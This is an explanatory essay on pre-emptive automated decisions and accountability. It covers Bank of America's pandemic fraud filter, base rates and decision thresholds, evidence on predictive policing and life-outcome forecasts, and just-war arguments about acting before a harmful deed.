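# Pre-emptive Automated Action and Accountability in Automated Decision Chains

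## Systems that collect data, judge and act without a person

An automated decision chain is a sequence in which machines collect data, analyse it and act on the result, often across several organisations. Banks use these chains to combat fraud, police forces to direct patrols, and governments to keep some travellers off aeroplanes. Van Toorn, O'Neill and colleagues (2024), in *Automation*, define automation as the use of technology, machines or software to perform tasks without human intervention. Automation in this sense is very old, but using it to act on forecasts is newer. An organisation takes pre-emptive action when it acts against a person or system because it predicts a deed that has not yet happened. If the prediction is wrong, someone has been restricted without cause, and it may be hard to establish who is accountable.

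### A bank that freezes accounts

Suppose a bank uses software to monitor every payment. A model built by an outside vendor uses these payments, and data the bank buys from other firms, to give each customer a score that estimates how likely the account is to be used for fraud in the coming days. If the score passes a threshold set by the bank, the software freezes the account without an employee reviewing the case first. Suppose also that a customer who is moving house sells her furniture online. Five strangers pay her in one evening, and she sends most of the money to her new landlord. Criminals who move stolen money through other people's accounts can produce a very similar pattern of payments, so her score jumps and the software freezes her account. The next morning, her card is declined at a supermarket.

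This bank is fictional, but Bank of America used a similar system during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for twelve American states. From September 2020, when cardholders reported that someone had taken money from their cards, the bank ran the reports through an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a report matched any one of them, the bank rejected the claim and, for most of the period, also froze the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, made these findings in its *Consent Order* (2022), a settlement in which the bank neither admitted nor denied them. Unlike the fictional bank's score, which concerns future fraud, the filter judged claims about past theft.

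### Why one automated step leads to the next

In *Automated Media*, the media scholar Mark Andrejevic (2020) describes how such chains grow through a "cascading logic of automation" that runs from collecting information through processing it to automated decisions. Sensors and payment systems record more than any staff could read, so an organisation that wants to use the data has to use software to analyse it. The response is then automated mostly for speed, since a forecast is little use once the predicted act has happened.

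The time left for a person to decide varies a great deal. Andrejevic, Dencik and Trere (2020), in *From pre-emption to slowness*, cite the makers of PredPol, a predictive policing product, whose goal was to predict where crime would occur in the next 10 to 12 hours. That is long enough to send a patrol, and for an officer to think about it. They also cite a start-up that claims its camera can recognise a punch after it starts and before it lands, which is too short a time for anyone to decide anything. The later steps of the cascade also encourage more data collection, which is the first step. The more an organisation trusts its forecasts, the more reason it has to act on them, and the more data it wants in order to improve them.

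Bank of America's records show that it automated its handling of fraud claims mainly because of their volume. Until late September 2020, an investigation could include comparing the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, checking cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder. But claims had surged throughout the summer, and in an internal presentation that September the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank also had reason to be alarmed about fraud. According to Vixio's *Bank Of America Fined $225m For Bad Fraud Detection During Pandemic*, it had distributed more than $250 billion to over 14 million people, and the US Department of Labor estimated that at least $163 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits nationwide could have been paid improperly, much of it through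 fraud. These pressures explain why the bank sorted claims by machine, but they explain less well why a single match should immediately shut a cardholder out, with no quick way to regain access.

Svensson (2020), in *Automated media*, a review of Andrejevic's book, calls the "cascade" metaphor somewhat deterministic and doubts that automated collection and processing must end in automated decisions. In the newsrooms he studied, people kept negotiating over which tasks to automate and how, though he grants that journalism may be an unusual case. Andrejevic's own work with Dencik and Trere gives the objection some support. They discuss British police forces where officers put their knowledge of the job above the machine's output, and they treat this friction as a limit on full automation.

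The engineering model in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divides a system's work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), and an organisation can choose how far to automate each one. The fictional bank could score its customers and only rank the results for its staff. It could let the software propose a freeze and wait for a person to agree, or let it hold one suspicious transfer for a few hours while the rest of the account stays open. In March 2021, Bank of America made a similar change by replacing freezes with blocks that cardholders could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself, though it continued to reject claims based on the filter alone until June. The cascade is therefore better understood as a pressure that organisations can resist rather than an inevitability, but resisting it means employing more staff,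 accepting delays or failing to stop some fraud.

### What a prediction is for

A forecast need not lead to action against anyone. Kerr and Earle, in *Prediction, Preemption, Presumption*, an essay on big data and the law, sort predictions by their purpose:

- A *consequential* prediction anticipates what will follow from a person's own action, so that the person can choose better. A lawyer who tells a client how a court is likely to rule makes one.
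- A *preferential* prediction guesses what a person will like, usually in order to sell it. Amazon's book recommendations are an example.
- A *pre-emptive* prediction serves to reduce a person's future options on purpose, and it usually takes the standpoint of a state or a company. Kerr and Earle's example is the no-fly list.

Kerr and Earle do not present their list as complete, and the categories depend more on how a forecast is used than on its mathematics. The fictional bank could use the same score to warn a customer that she may be dealing with a swindler, which would be a consequential use, or to freeze her account. They worry about the second use because they think prediction there replaces proof and weakens the presumption of innocence.

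Andrejevic and colleagues use "pre-emption" more loosely than Kerr and Earle do. They include Amazon's patent for "anticipatory shipping", a method of starting delivery before the customer orders. Kerr and Earle's narrower sense is the one that matters for accountability, because a frozen account takes a choice away from the customer, while she can send an unwanted parcel back.

Pre-emption also differs from three older ways of dealing with wrongdoing. Punishment responds to an act that has already happened. Deterrence depends on people weighing a threatened penalty and holding back, whereas a freeze works even on a customer who doesn't know anyone is watching. Long-range prevention addresses underlying causes, such as Andrejevic's examples of poverty and educational opportunity in *Pre-emption*, while pre-emption addresses the act as it emerges.

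In practice, the lines between pre-emption, deterrence and prevention can blur. *To Preempt a Thief* (Andrejevic, 2017) recounts how a Chicago police officer visited 22-year-old Robert McDaniel at home to warn him that the police were watching him. A computer program had reportedly put McDaniel on a "heat list" of roughly 400 people it rated most likely to be involved in violent crime. A forecast prompted the visit, but the visit was deterrence, because it could work only if McDaniel heeded the warning. Bank of America could have tried prevention. *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (Altshuler Berzon, 2026), a notice from a law firm that represents cardholders against the bank, includes the allegation that the bank made the thefts possible by leaving basic security features off its cards.

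### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written as part of work on the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the ordinary use of the word, which can mean almost anything good about an institution. An actor can be an individual or an organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist.

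Under Bovens's definition, a bank that publishes a description of its fraud model is being transparent, which helps, but it is not being held to account, because nobody in particular has to examine the description. A bank that answers a customer's questions but risks nothing by answering badly is not being held to account either. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from supplying information voluntarily. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish, and because a forum may also approve or reward. A scoring model cannot be an actor under this definition because it is neither an individual nor an organisation, so the account has to come from the people and firms that built it, bought it and set its threshold.

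Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. Causal responsibility concerns what brought about an outcome, which can be a faulty data feed as well as a manager. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong without a good excuse. When a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the usual conditions for it, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to compensate, and it does not always require an admission of fault. Bank of America, for example, accepted a $100 million penalty from the CFPB and an obligation to repay cardholders without admitting any of the findings about its conduct. Accountability is the process in which a forum resolves such matters. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes this process as including establishing facts,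 assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards and being able to sanction.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes people's role while a system runs. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement. The terms are common in writing on weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. He also notes that the image of a human in the loop is appealing and reassuring.

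The reassurance depends on which loop the speaker means, and *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, criticizes many people who use the phrase for never specifying it. Suppose a risk committee at the fictional bank approves the threshold once a year. The committee is in the loop for setting policy, but no human is in the loop when the system freezes the furniture seller's account. If a clerk looks at her case after she complains, the guide calls this "after-the-loop" review. A person's presence also doesn't settle who should answer for an error. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes ways such arrangements fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against laws that make that person a scapegoat.

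### Where accountability can fail

Under Bovens's definition, accountability can fail at several points in the furniture seller's case. The firm that sold data about her to the bank has never dealt with her, and she may not know that it exists, so she cannot bring it before any forum. The vendor knows how the model turns payments into a score, and the bank knows what it does with the score. Each can truthfully refer her to the other, and she may never get a complete explanation. Somebody at the bank chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier, by weighing losses from fraud against wrongly frozen accounts. If that person left no record of the reasons, a court or regulator that asks later will have little to examine. In the real case, the CFPB did consider this early stage, and concluded that Bank of America knew or should have known, before it switched the filter on, that some of the accounts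 it caught would belong to honest customers.

Accountability can fail as soon as an account is frozen if the bank doesn't notify the customer. Bank of America sent Californians letters that rejected their claims but did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020 it sent a separate letter several days after the freeze, but some cardholders never got one. Those who called waited for hours, and the bank or its contractors falsely told some of them that the state's benefits agency had ordered the freeze, which could lead them to take their questions to the wrong organization.

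The office she is told to contact may also lack the capacity to reply. Until March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians with frozen accounts to the same state agency to prove their identity again. In July 2020 the agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The bank had not told the agency about the filter beforehand. It made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, all of whom had some power to put pressure on the bank.

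Even a forum with power and time would have difficulty judging the fictional case, because the freeze prevents anyone from seeing what the customer would have done. Consequences can also come late. In *Yick v. Bank of America* (2021) a federal court barred the bank from considering the filter's results when investigating or resolving California cardholders' claims. The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* announced the regulators' penalties in July 2022, including $125 million from a second agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In August 2026, nearly six years after the bank introduced the filter, a federal judge ruled that the bank must face trial on the claims of more than 100,000 Californians, according to the Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). The people whose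 accounts the filter froze had gone weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits, and some had lost a home or a car in that time.

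## From a score to an action: base rates and thresholds

The furniture seller lost the use of her card because her score passed the bank's threshold. How often a freeze like hers hits a real fraudster depends on the model, the threshold, and how rare fraud is among the bank's customers. The rarity of fraud is easy to overlook, and it can matter more than the quality of the model.

### What a frozen account says about its owner

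A model's scores are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 8% of customers who score 8% go on to commit fraud. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every customer the average fraud rate as a score would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whose accounts to freeze. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how well a system separates fraudsters from everyone else. Sensitivity is the share of fraudsters the system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest customers whose accounts it freezes.

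Precision is the share of people acted against who would have committed the deed. In the bank's case, it is the chance that a customer with a frozen account is a fraudster, and neither of these figures gives it. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the bank freezes the accounts of one honest customer in a hundred, not that one freeze in a hundred is wrong. Because a bank has many honest customers, the share of freezes that are wrong can be much higher than 1%.

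Suppose the bank has 1,000,000 customers and 1 in 1,000 would commit fraud. This share, the base rate, gives 1,000 fraudsters and 999,000 honest customers. The bank can set a loose threshold, which catches 90% of fraudsters with a false-positive rate of 1%, or a strict one, which catches 60% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters frozen | 900 | 600 |
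| Fraudsters missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest customers frozen | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 38% |

Under the loose threshold, the bank freezes the accounts of about eleven honest customers for every fraudster it stops. It could still truthfully advertise that the system classifies 99% of customers correctly, even though a bank that never froze an account would classify 99.9% correctly.

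The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the false-positive rate, then a share *s* × *b* of all customers are fraudsters whom the bank freezes, and a share *q* × (1 − *b*) are honest customers whom it freezes. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

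precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *q*(1 − *b*))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) rewrites this formula using the likelihood ratio, *s* divided by *q*, which measures how much more often a system flags the guilty than the innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt before a flag by this ratio gives the odds that the flag is correct. At the fictional bank the odds start at 1 to 999, so the ratio must be at least 999 for a freeze to be right at least half the time. The loose threshold has a ratio of 90 and the strict one a ratio of 600.

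Real tools for predicting violence fall far below those figures. Pollanen used public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its "high risk" flag for violence caught 39.6% of those who reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who didn't, a ratio of 4.3. Under a broad definition of violence, 17.3% of the group reoffended violently, so precision was 47%. But in most American jurisdictions, only 2% to 5% of defendants released before trial are rearrested for a violent felony. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio gives a precision of 12%.

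A vendor cannot solve this problem by recalibrating the scores. Recalibration can correct a score of 60% that should have been 12%, but it leaves the defendants in the same order, so the court would still flag the same people after adjusting its threshold to match. Precision will rise only if the vendor adds information that better separates dangerous defendants from harmless ones, or if the court uses a stricter threshold and misses more dangerous defendants.

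### Where to put the threshold

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a customer will commit fraud, *F* the cost of freezing an honest customer and *M* the cost of failing to freeze a fraudster. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Freezing the account is a mistake only if the customer is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving the account open is a mistake only if she is a fraudster, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Freezing is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

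*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed fraud and a wrongful freeze are equally bad, the bank should act when the score is above 50%. If a missed fraud costs $1,800 and a wrongful freeze costs $200, it should act above 10%. The rule treats the score as a probability, so the scores need to be calibrated.

The rule applies to each customer's own probability, which near the threshold can be much lower than the system's overall precision. When the fictional bank moves from the strict threshold to the loose one, it freezes 9,291 more accounts, and only 300 of them belong to fraudsters. That is about 3%, compared with 8% for all the accounts frozen at the loose threshold. With a cut-off of 10%, the bank should not freeze those additional accounts.

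Both simplifying assumptions tend to make the threshold too low. If a freeze stops only half of the frauds, because some criminals have already moved the money, acting brings half the benefit and the threshold in the example rises from 10% to about 18%. It rises further if acting causes harm or expense even when the forecast is right. For example, a jailed defendant loses his liberty even if he would have reoffended, and the public pays to hold him.

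Any threshold implies a view, stated or not, about how bad each of the two mistakes is relative to the other. A bank that freezes accounts at a 10% probability of fraud treats a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a wrongful freeze. The same reasoning applies to legal standards of proof. Pollanen cites a 1982 survey in which American federal judges put "clear and convincing evidence" at about 75% on average. Someone who acts only above 75% treats a wrongful action as three times as bad as a failure to act. A court that detained everyone flagged at a precision of 12% would be making nearly the opposite judgement, because the policy is justified only if preventing one violent offence outweighs more than seven needless detentions. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose cost-benefit analysis Pollanen also cites, concluded that detention requires a probability well above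 50%, though some people would accept the 12% policy if the offence were murder and the detention lasted a weekend.

### Who chooses the threshold and who pays for mistakes

Deciding how many wrongful freezes one missed fraud is worth is a moral judgement that payment data can't settle. It often falls to whoever configures the software. At the fictional bank, that could be a risk committee, or the vendor if the bank keeps the default setting. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that government agencies often don't recognise that they are handing policy decisions to the developers when they buy such a system. They also find that for most applications there is no consensus on how to weigh the two kinds of error.

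A threshold can also be wrong because someone chose it for a different population. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that American courts use, built it on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Courts there detain too many people because the tool's risk categories overstate the danger.

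Whoever chooses the threshold may not bear all the costs of errors. Suppose a wrongful freeze costs $200, of which the bank bears $20 for a call to its helpline and the customer bears $180 in late fees, lost time and distress. The bank also bears the whole $1,800 cost of each missed fraud. If it counts only its own costs, its cut-off falls from 10% to about 1%, and the loose threshold becomes the better choice for the bank. Compared with the strict threshold, the loose one saves the bank about $360,000 and costs honest customers about $1.6 million. This can happen without anyone at the bank being careless or malicious. A rule that made the bank compensate customers for wrongful freezes would change its calculation without changing the model.

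The harm from false alarms also falls unevenly among the people the system judges. In the Broward County data, COMPAS flagged 14.2% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend violently and 4.9% of the white ones. One explanation, offered by Pollanen, is that heavy policing gives people longer records, including people who will never commit a violent offence. This makes it harder for tools that count past arrests to distinguish them from people who will. Pollanen proves this for a simplified model and treats the Broward County figures as an illustration, because they cannot establish what caused the gap. If this explanation is right, a single threshold for everyone still puts more of the false alarms on heavily policed neighbourhoods.

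### How accurate forecasts have proved

The bank's sensitivity and false-positive rates are invented, and independent tests of deployed systems are scarce. One of the clearest tests examined software from Geolitica, formerly PredPol, that told police where to patrol. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the software's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the city's police between February and December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime, a shift of just under 12 hours and a box about 500 feet square. Plainfield police rarely used the software, and the journalists excluded the few boxes that officers had visited, because a patrol might have deterred the predicted crime.

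That left 23,631 forecasts, of which fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). For robbery and aggravated assault, 0.6% of the forecasts were correct, and for burglary 0.1%. The software anticipated only 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types it covered. These figures may leave out some correct forecasts, since many victims never go to the police. The base rate also explains part of the result, because a robbery in any one box on any one shift is extremely unlikely. The Markup judged the software "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". Even very low precision could be acceptable if a false alarm only sent an officer down a quiet street. But the journalists had already found, across 38 jurisdictions, that the software disproportionately sent officers to poorer, Black and Latino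 neighbourhoods, where residents may not experience an extra patrol as harmless.

The Fragile Families Challenge, which reported its results in 2020, tested forecasts about individuals more systematically. Researchers competed to predict six outcomes, including eviction and a parent's layoff, for American 15-year-olds and their families. They used surveys taken between the children's birth and age 9. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, reports that 160 teams submitted predictions for families whose results the organisers had held back. No team came close to accurate predictions, and the best entries only modestly outperformed a four-variable model designed by an expert.

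Six outcomes are few, and the organisers might have chosen unusually hard ones. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone, the median accuracy was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included the teenagers' height and whether their parents were married to each other. A model with a single variable trailed the elaborate ones by a median of only 0.01.

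These results come from only 2,121 families, but *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) largely rules out the small sample as the explanation. In that study, 147 researchers predicted who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years, and some of the teams had access to government records on about 6 million people. In the records, 15% of people had a child. The best model using them found 64% of those people, and 55% of the people it picked out did have a child. Adding data beyond about 100,000 people improved predictions little, and a language model trained on life histories did no better than older methods. For an event as rare as fraud at the fictional bank, a model with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.7%.

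Forecasts based on a much smaller survey were better, with a precision of 91%, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A system that looks for future wrongdoers can rarely use that kind of information, since a person planning a fraud has a strong reason to lie about it. Sivak and colleagues also estimated that, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance, even an ideal model based on the survey would find only 83% to 99% of the births. The best real model found 66%, well below that limit.

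These findings don't apply directly to every pre-emptive system. The Dutch forecasts were made three years ahead and the American ones six, which leaves time for unexpected events to change a life. The bank forecasts only a few days ahead and monitors payments as they happen, so its predictions may be much more accurate. Cantrell and colleagues point out that many deployed tools also predict over weeks or months, but add that their own test was easier than real use in one respect, because they trained and tested their models on children born in the same years. Newer methods may also help with some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports success with essays by Britons born in 1958, but predicting educational attainment is very different from predicting a single future crime. The evidence is strongest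 against long-range forecasts of individual events, such as Chicago's heat list of people likely to be involved in violence.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues believe the problems go beyond accuracy. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. This definition covers the fictional bank's freezes, but not Geolitica's forecasts, which concern places, or Bank of America's filter, which judged claims about past theft. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers chose eight widely used or consequential systems, including COMPAS and a tool that predicts child maltreatment, and tested each against seven objections.

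Their main objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may have a high risk of dropping out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also cause what it was meant to prevent, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. Developers tend to predict what they can measure, such as arrests, instead of what they care about, such as crime. Models are less accurate for people who differ from those in the training data, and social outcomes are hard to predict in any case. When two groups have different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect score cannot have the same error rates for both. People who know which factors a model uses can change their behaviour to improve their scores, and those who know the most benefit most. Proper explanations and appeals take staff and time, which uses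 up the savings that made automation attractive.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each use before deployment, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. The presumption is weaker where little is at stake, as with advertisements for holidays. As alternatives, they suggest simpler rules that people can inspect, and lotteries for scarce goods such as college places, though they doubt a lottery would be suitable for setting bail.

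The argument for moving the burden of proof is persuasive where a system can jail people or take away their income. The claim that all seven objections apply everywhere has less support. For one life insurance tool, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the researchers attribute to companies' secrecy. Several of the objections also apply to people. A judge, for example, must also predict what someone will do, using much the same records, and may be no better at explaining the prediction.

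### Whether human judges do better

Defenders of algorithms make this comparison. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail in the United States, where judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial or let him go. The decision depends on a prediction of what he would do if released. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author, says the study found that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Different judges also treat similar defendants very differently, and the same judge's decisions can vary from day to day.

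If judges make both kinds of mistake at once, a court could swap some of the people it jails for some of those it releases. Crime would then fall with the same number of people in jail, or the court could jail fewer people with no more crime. This argument doesn't depend on how *F* compares with *M*, because a better ranking can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. It is hard to test, though, because nobody sees what jailed defendants would have done if released.

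Whether machines outperform people also depends on which machine and which people a study compares. Wang and colleagues cite research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who found that COMPAS was no more accurate than volunteers with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model with two variables nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137. The arithmetic of base rates applies to judges as much as to software. An algorithm could rank defendants better than any judge and still be wrong about most of the people it flags as at risk of committing violence.

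Bail is also a special case because someone has to decide about every defendant. If the algorithm doesn't do it, a judge will, so it makes sense to ask which makes fewer mistakes. The fictional bank doesn't have to decide about every customer. No employee would have examined all 1,000,000 customers and frozen 10,890 accounts by hand, and without the software most of those accounts would have stayed open. To justify the freezes, the bank has to show that they do more good than leaving the accounts alone, with the customers' losses included in *F*. Even that would leave open whether a probability is a good enough reason to use coercion against someone.

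## Whether it can be right to act before the deed

Most people accept some coercion before a harmful act happens. If a man on a station platform raises his hands to push a stranger in front of a train, a bystander may grab him without waiting for the push. Locking the same man up a year earlier, because people with his history often turn violent, seems very different even if it would save the same life. The bank's freezing of accounts falls somewhere between these two cases.

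### The argument for restraint

A defender of pre-emptive action against a particular person can argue from four premises:

1. This person will probably commit a serious wrong unless someone restrains her.
2. Restraint is the least harmful way to prevent the wrong.
3. The restraint prevents more harm than it causes.
4. She has no overriding claim against it.

If all four premises are true, it is hard to deny that restraining her is permissible. Her potential victims are blameless too, and a pensioner about to lose his savings to a swindler has a strong claim to protection. Critics therefore have to show that at least one of the premises is false, or that nobody can establish it in time.

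The first premise is false of most customers whose accounts the fictional bank freezes, even under the strict threshold. A defender can weaken the premise to claim only that the risk is serious. That is sensible when the possible harm is grave. Police, for example, clear a building after a credible bomb threat without waiting until a bomb is more likely than not. But under the weaker premise, the person restrained might well have done nothing wrong if left alone, so the rest of the argument must be stronger. The word "unless" also matters, because freezing an account that a criminal has already emptied prevents nothing. Whether records of other people's conduct can prove anything about this person is a separate question of evidence.

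Restraint is the least harmful means only if no alternative, including waiting, would do less harm. McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that many people would think a state justified in attacking first if it had compelling evidence of a future unjust attack, could not defend itself as well or with as little loss later, and peaceful means had failed or looked likely to fail. The fictional bank would often fail the second condition, because it could telephone the furniture seller or hold her payment to the landlord until the morning. Either would take staff time, but the premise concerns the least harmful option, which may not be the cheapest for the bank.

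The third premise requires weighing harms, as choosing a threshold does. But software applies one rule to every customer, so the bank has to consider all the consequences of having the rule, including what would happen if others adopted it. McMahan sees a similar problem with preventive war. The Bush administration justified invading Iraq in 2003 mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. Critics replied that all three claims were also true of the United States, which had a habit of threatening Iraq. Anyone who acts on a forecast should be willing to have the same standard applied to them, but a bank that freezes accounts at an 8% chance of fraud would hardly accept a regulator closing its branches at an 8% chance of misconduct.

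The fourth premise is the most disputed, because it can fail even when the forecast is very accurate and the benefits are large. A surgeon may not take a healthy person's organs to save five patients, however reliable the operation is. If people have a similar claim not to be coerced for things they have not done, better prediction will not remove that claim.

### How close the deed must be

One traditional answer is that force is permissible only when the wrong is about to happen. The best-known statement of this standard comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers were using the boat to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, attacked the moored boat, set it on fire and sent it towards the falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster,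 the American secretary of state, replied in an April 1841 letter to the British minister in Washington that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017) reproduces the letter.

Webster also said this would require Britain to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that its men could not wait for daylight, that seizing the boat would not have been enough, and that they could not try to separate the innocent from the guilty. Their actions also had to stay within the limits of the necessity. Most of these demands concern lesser measures, so they amount to a strict version of the second premise.

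Webster's "no moment for deliberation" describes the threat, so a bank cannot meet his standard by building a machine that acts fast without deliberating. There is no time to deliberate if a stolen payment will leave the country in ten seconds. But if the forecast covers the next few days, there is time to make a telephone call, and there were months to think about the rule before anyone switched the software on.

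Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, considers Webster's standard too strict. He would allow a state to strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a real danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. In the weeks before it, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Its president, Nasser, announced that if war came the goal would be Israel's destruction. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the fighting, so an attack may not have been imminent, but he still judges Israel's first strike legitimate. Israel's army depended on reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt could leave its regular troops on the border indefinitely.

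A high score does not meet even this looser standard. Walzer requires "current and particular signs", whereas the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel gave weight to a neighbour's growing power and its earlier signs of greed and ambition. A model that rates someone as dangerous because of his age, address and old arrests relies on the kind of evidence Vattel accepted and Walzer rejects. The furniture seller's five payments are at least current, but they do not show an intent to injure anyone. Walzer adds that states may have to act sooner than individuals because they have no police to call. A bank and its customers can turn to the police and courts, which is a reason to hold the bank to a stricter standard than a threatened state.

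McMahan separates three kinds of defence by their timing. Ordinary defence repels an attack in progress, pre-emptive defence averts an imminent one, and preventive defence averts a threat that is further off. He uses "pre-emptive" more narrowly than Kerr and Earle, whose example, the no-fly list, would usually count as preventive under his definitions. International lawyers agree that preventive war is illegal, but they disagree about whether a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent, because the United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

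Stopping an attack is easier to justify once it is under way. The evidence is usually much better because the attacker has shown what he intends. There is no time to fetch the police, and he has less opportunity to change his mind. The restraint can also be brief and limited. Grabbing the man on the platform takes a few seconds, while preventing an attack at some unknown date could mean confining him for years.

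McMahan argues that the differences in evidence and opportunity are matters of degree. An attacker with his fist raised may still repent, or collapse with a kidney stone. A distant attack can also be more certain than an imminent one, as in his Paralysis Case. You have an illness that will leave you completely but temporarily paralysed in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you while you cannot move, and you find his detailed plans in a diary. He persuades the police that your illness is making you paranoid, and you cannot hide because only one hospital can keep you alive. If killing him now is the only way to survive, McMahan thinks it would be justified, and it is hard to see why you should have to wait until you can no longer defend yourself. This is a very strong case for early action, and it shows that imminence matters mainly because it tends to come with strong evidence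 and a lack of alternatives. But unlike the furniture seller, who has only sold a sofa, the enemy has already been plotting a murder.

### Liability and quarantine

Someone who restrains another person can defend doing so in two ways. Under the self-defence model, the target's own conduct has made him liable to the restraint, meaning he has lost the right to object to it. Under the quarantine model, the target is blameless and keeps that right, but the need to protect others is great enough to override it.

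McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, so a person can be liable before beginning an attack. He describes a woman whose violent, jealous husband holds her captive in their house. In two days the army will send him overseas for a year, and she reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but McMahan thinks that the captivity and the threat to her life together can, because the captivity both points to the later attack and makes it easier. If the husband's only present offence were cheating on his taxes, it would not make him liable, even if it somehow helped to predict violence. McMahan suspects that liability may require a causal connection like the one between the captivity and the later attack, though he leaves open whether a weaker connection would be enough.

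He illustrates the quarantine model with the Future Killer Case. A rare combination of genes gives its carriers a more than 99% chance of becoming serial killers, even with the best treatment. Doctors find it in a five-year-old boy who torments animals and bullies his playmates but has committed no crime. Many people would reluctantly agree to keep him away from others for life if nothing gentler would work. McMahan accepts that this may be permissible, but argues it would still be unjust to the boy, who has done nothing to make himself liable. Society would owe him compensation that it does not owe convicted criminals, and might have to go to great lengths to make his life as normal and happy as possible.

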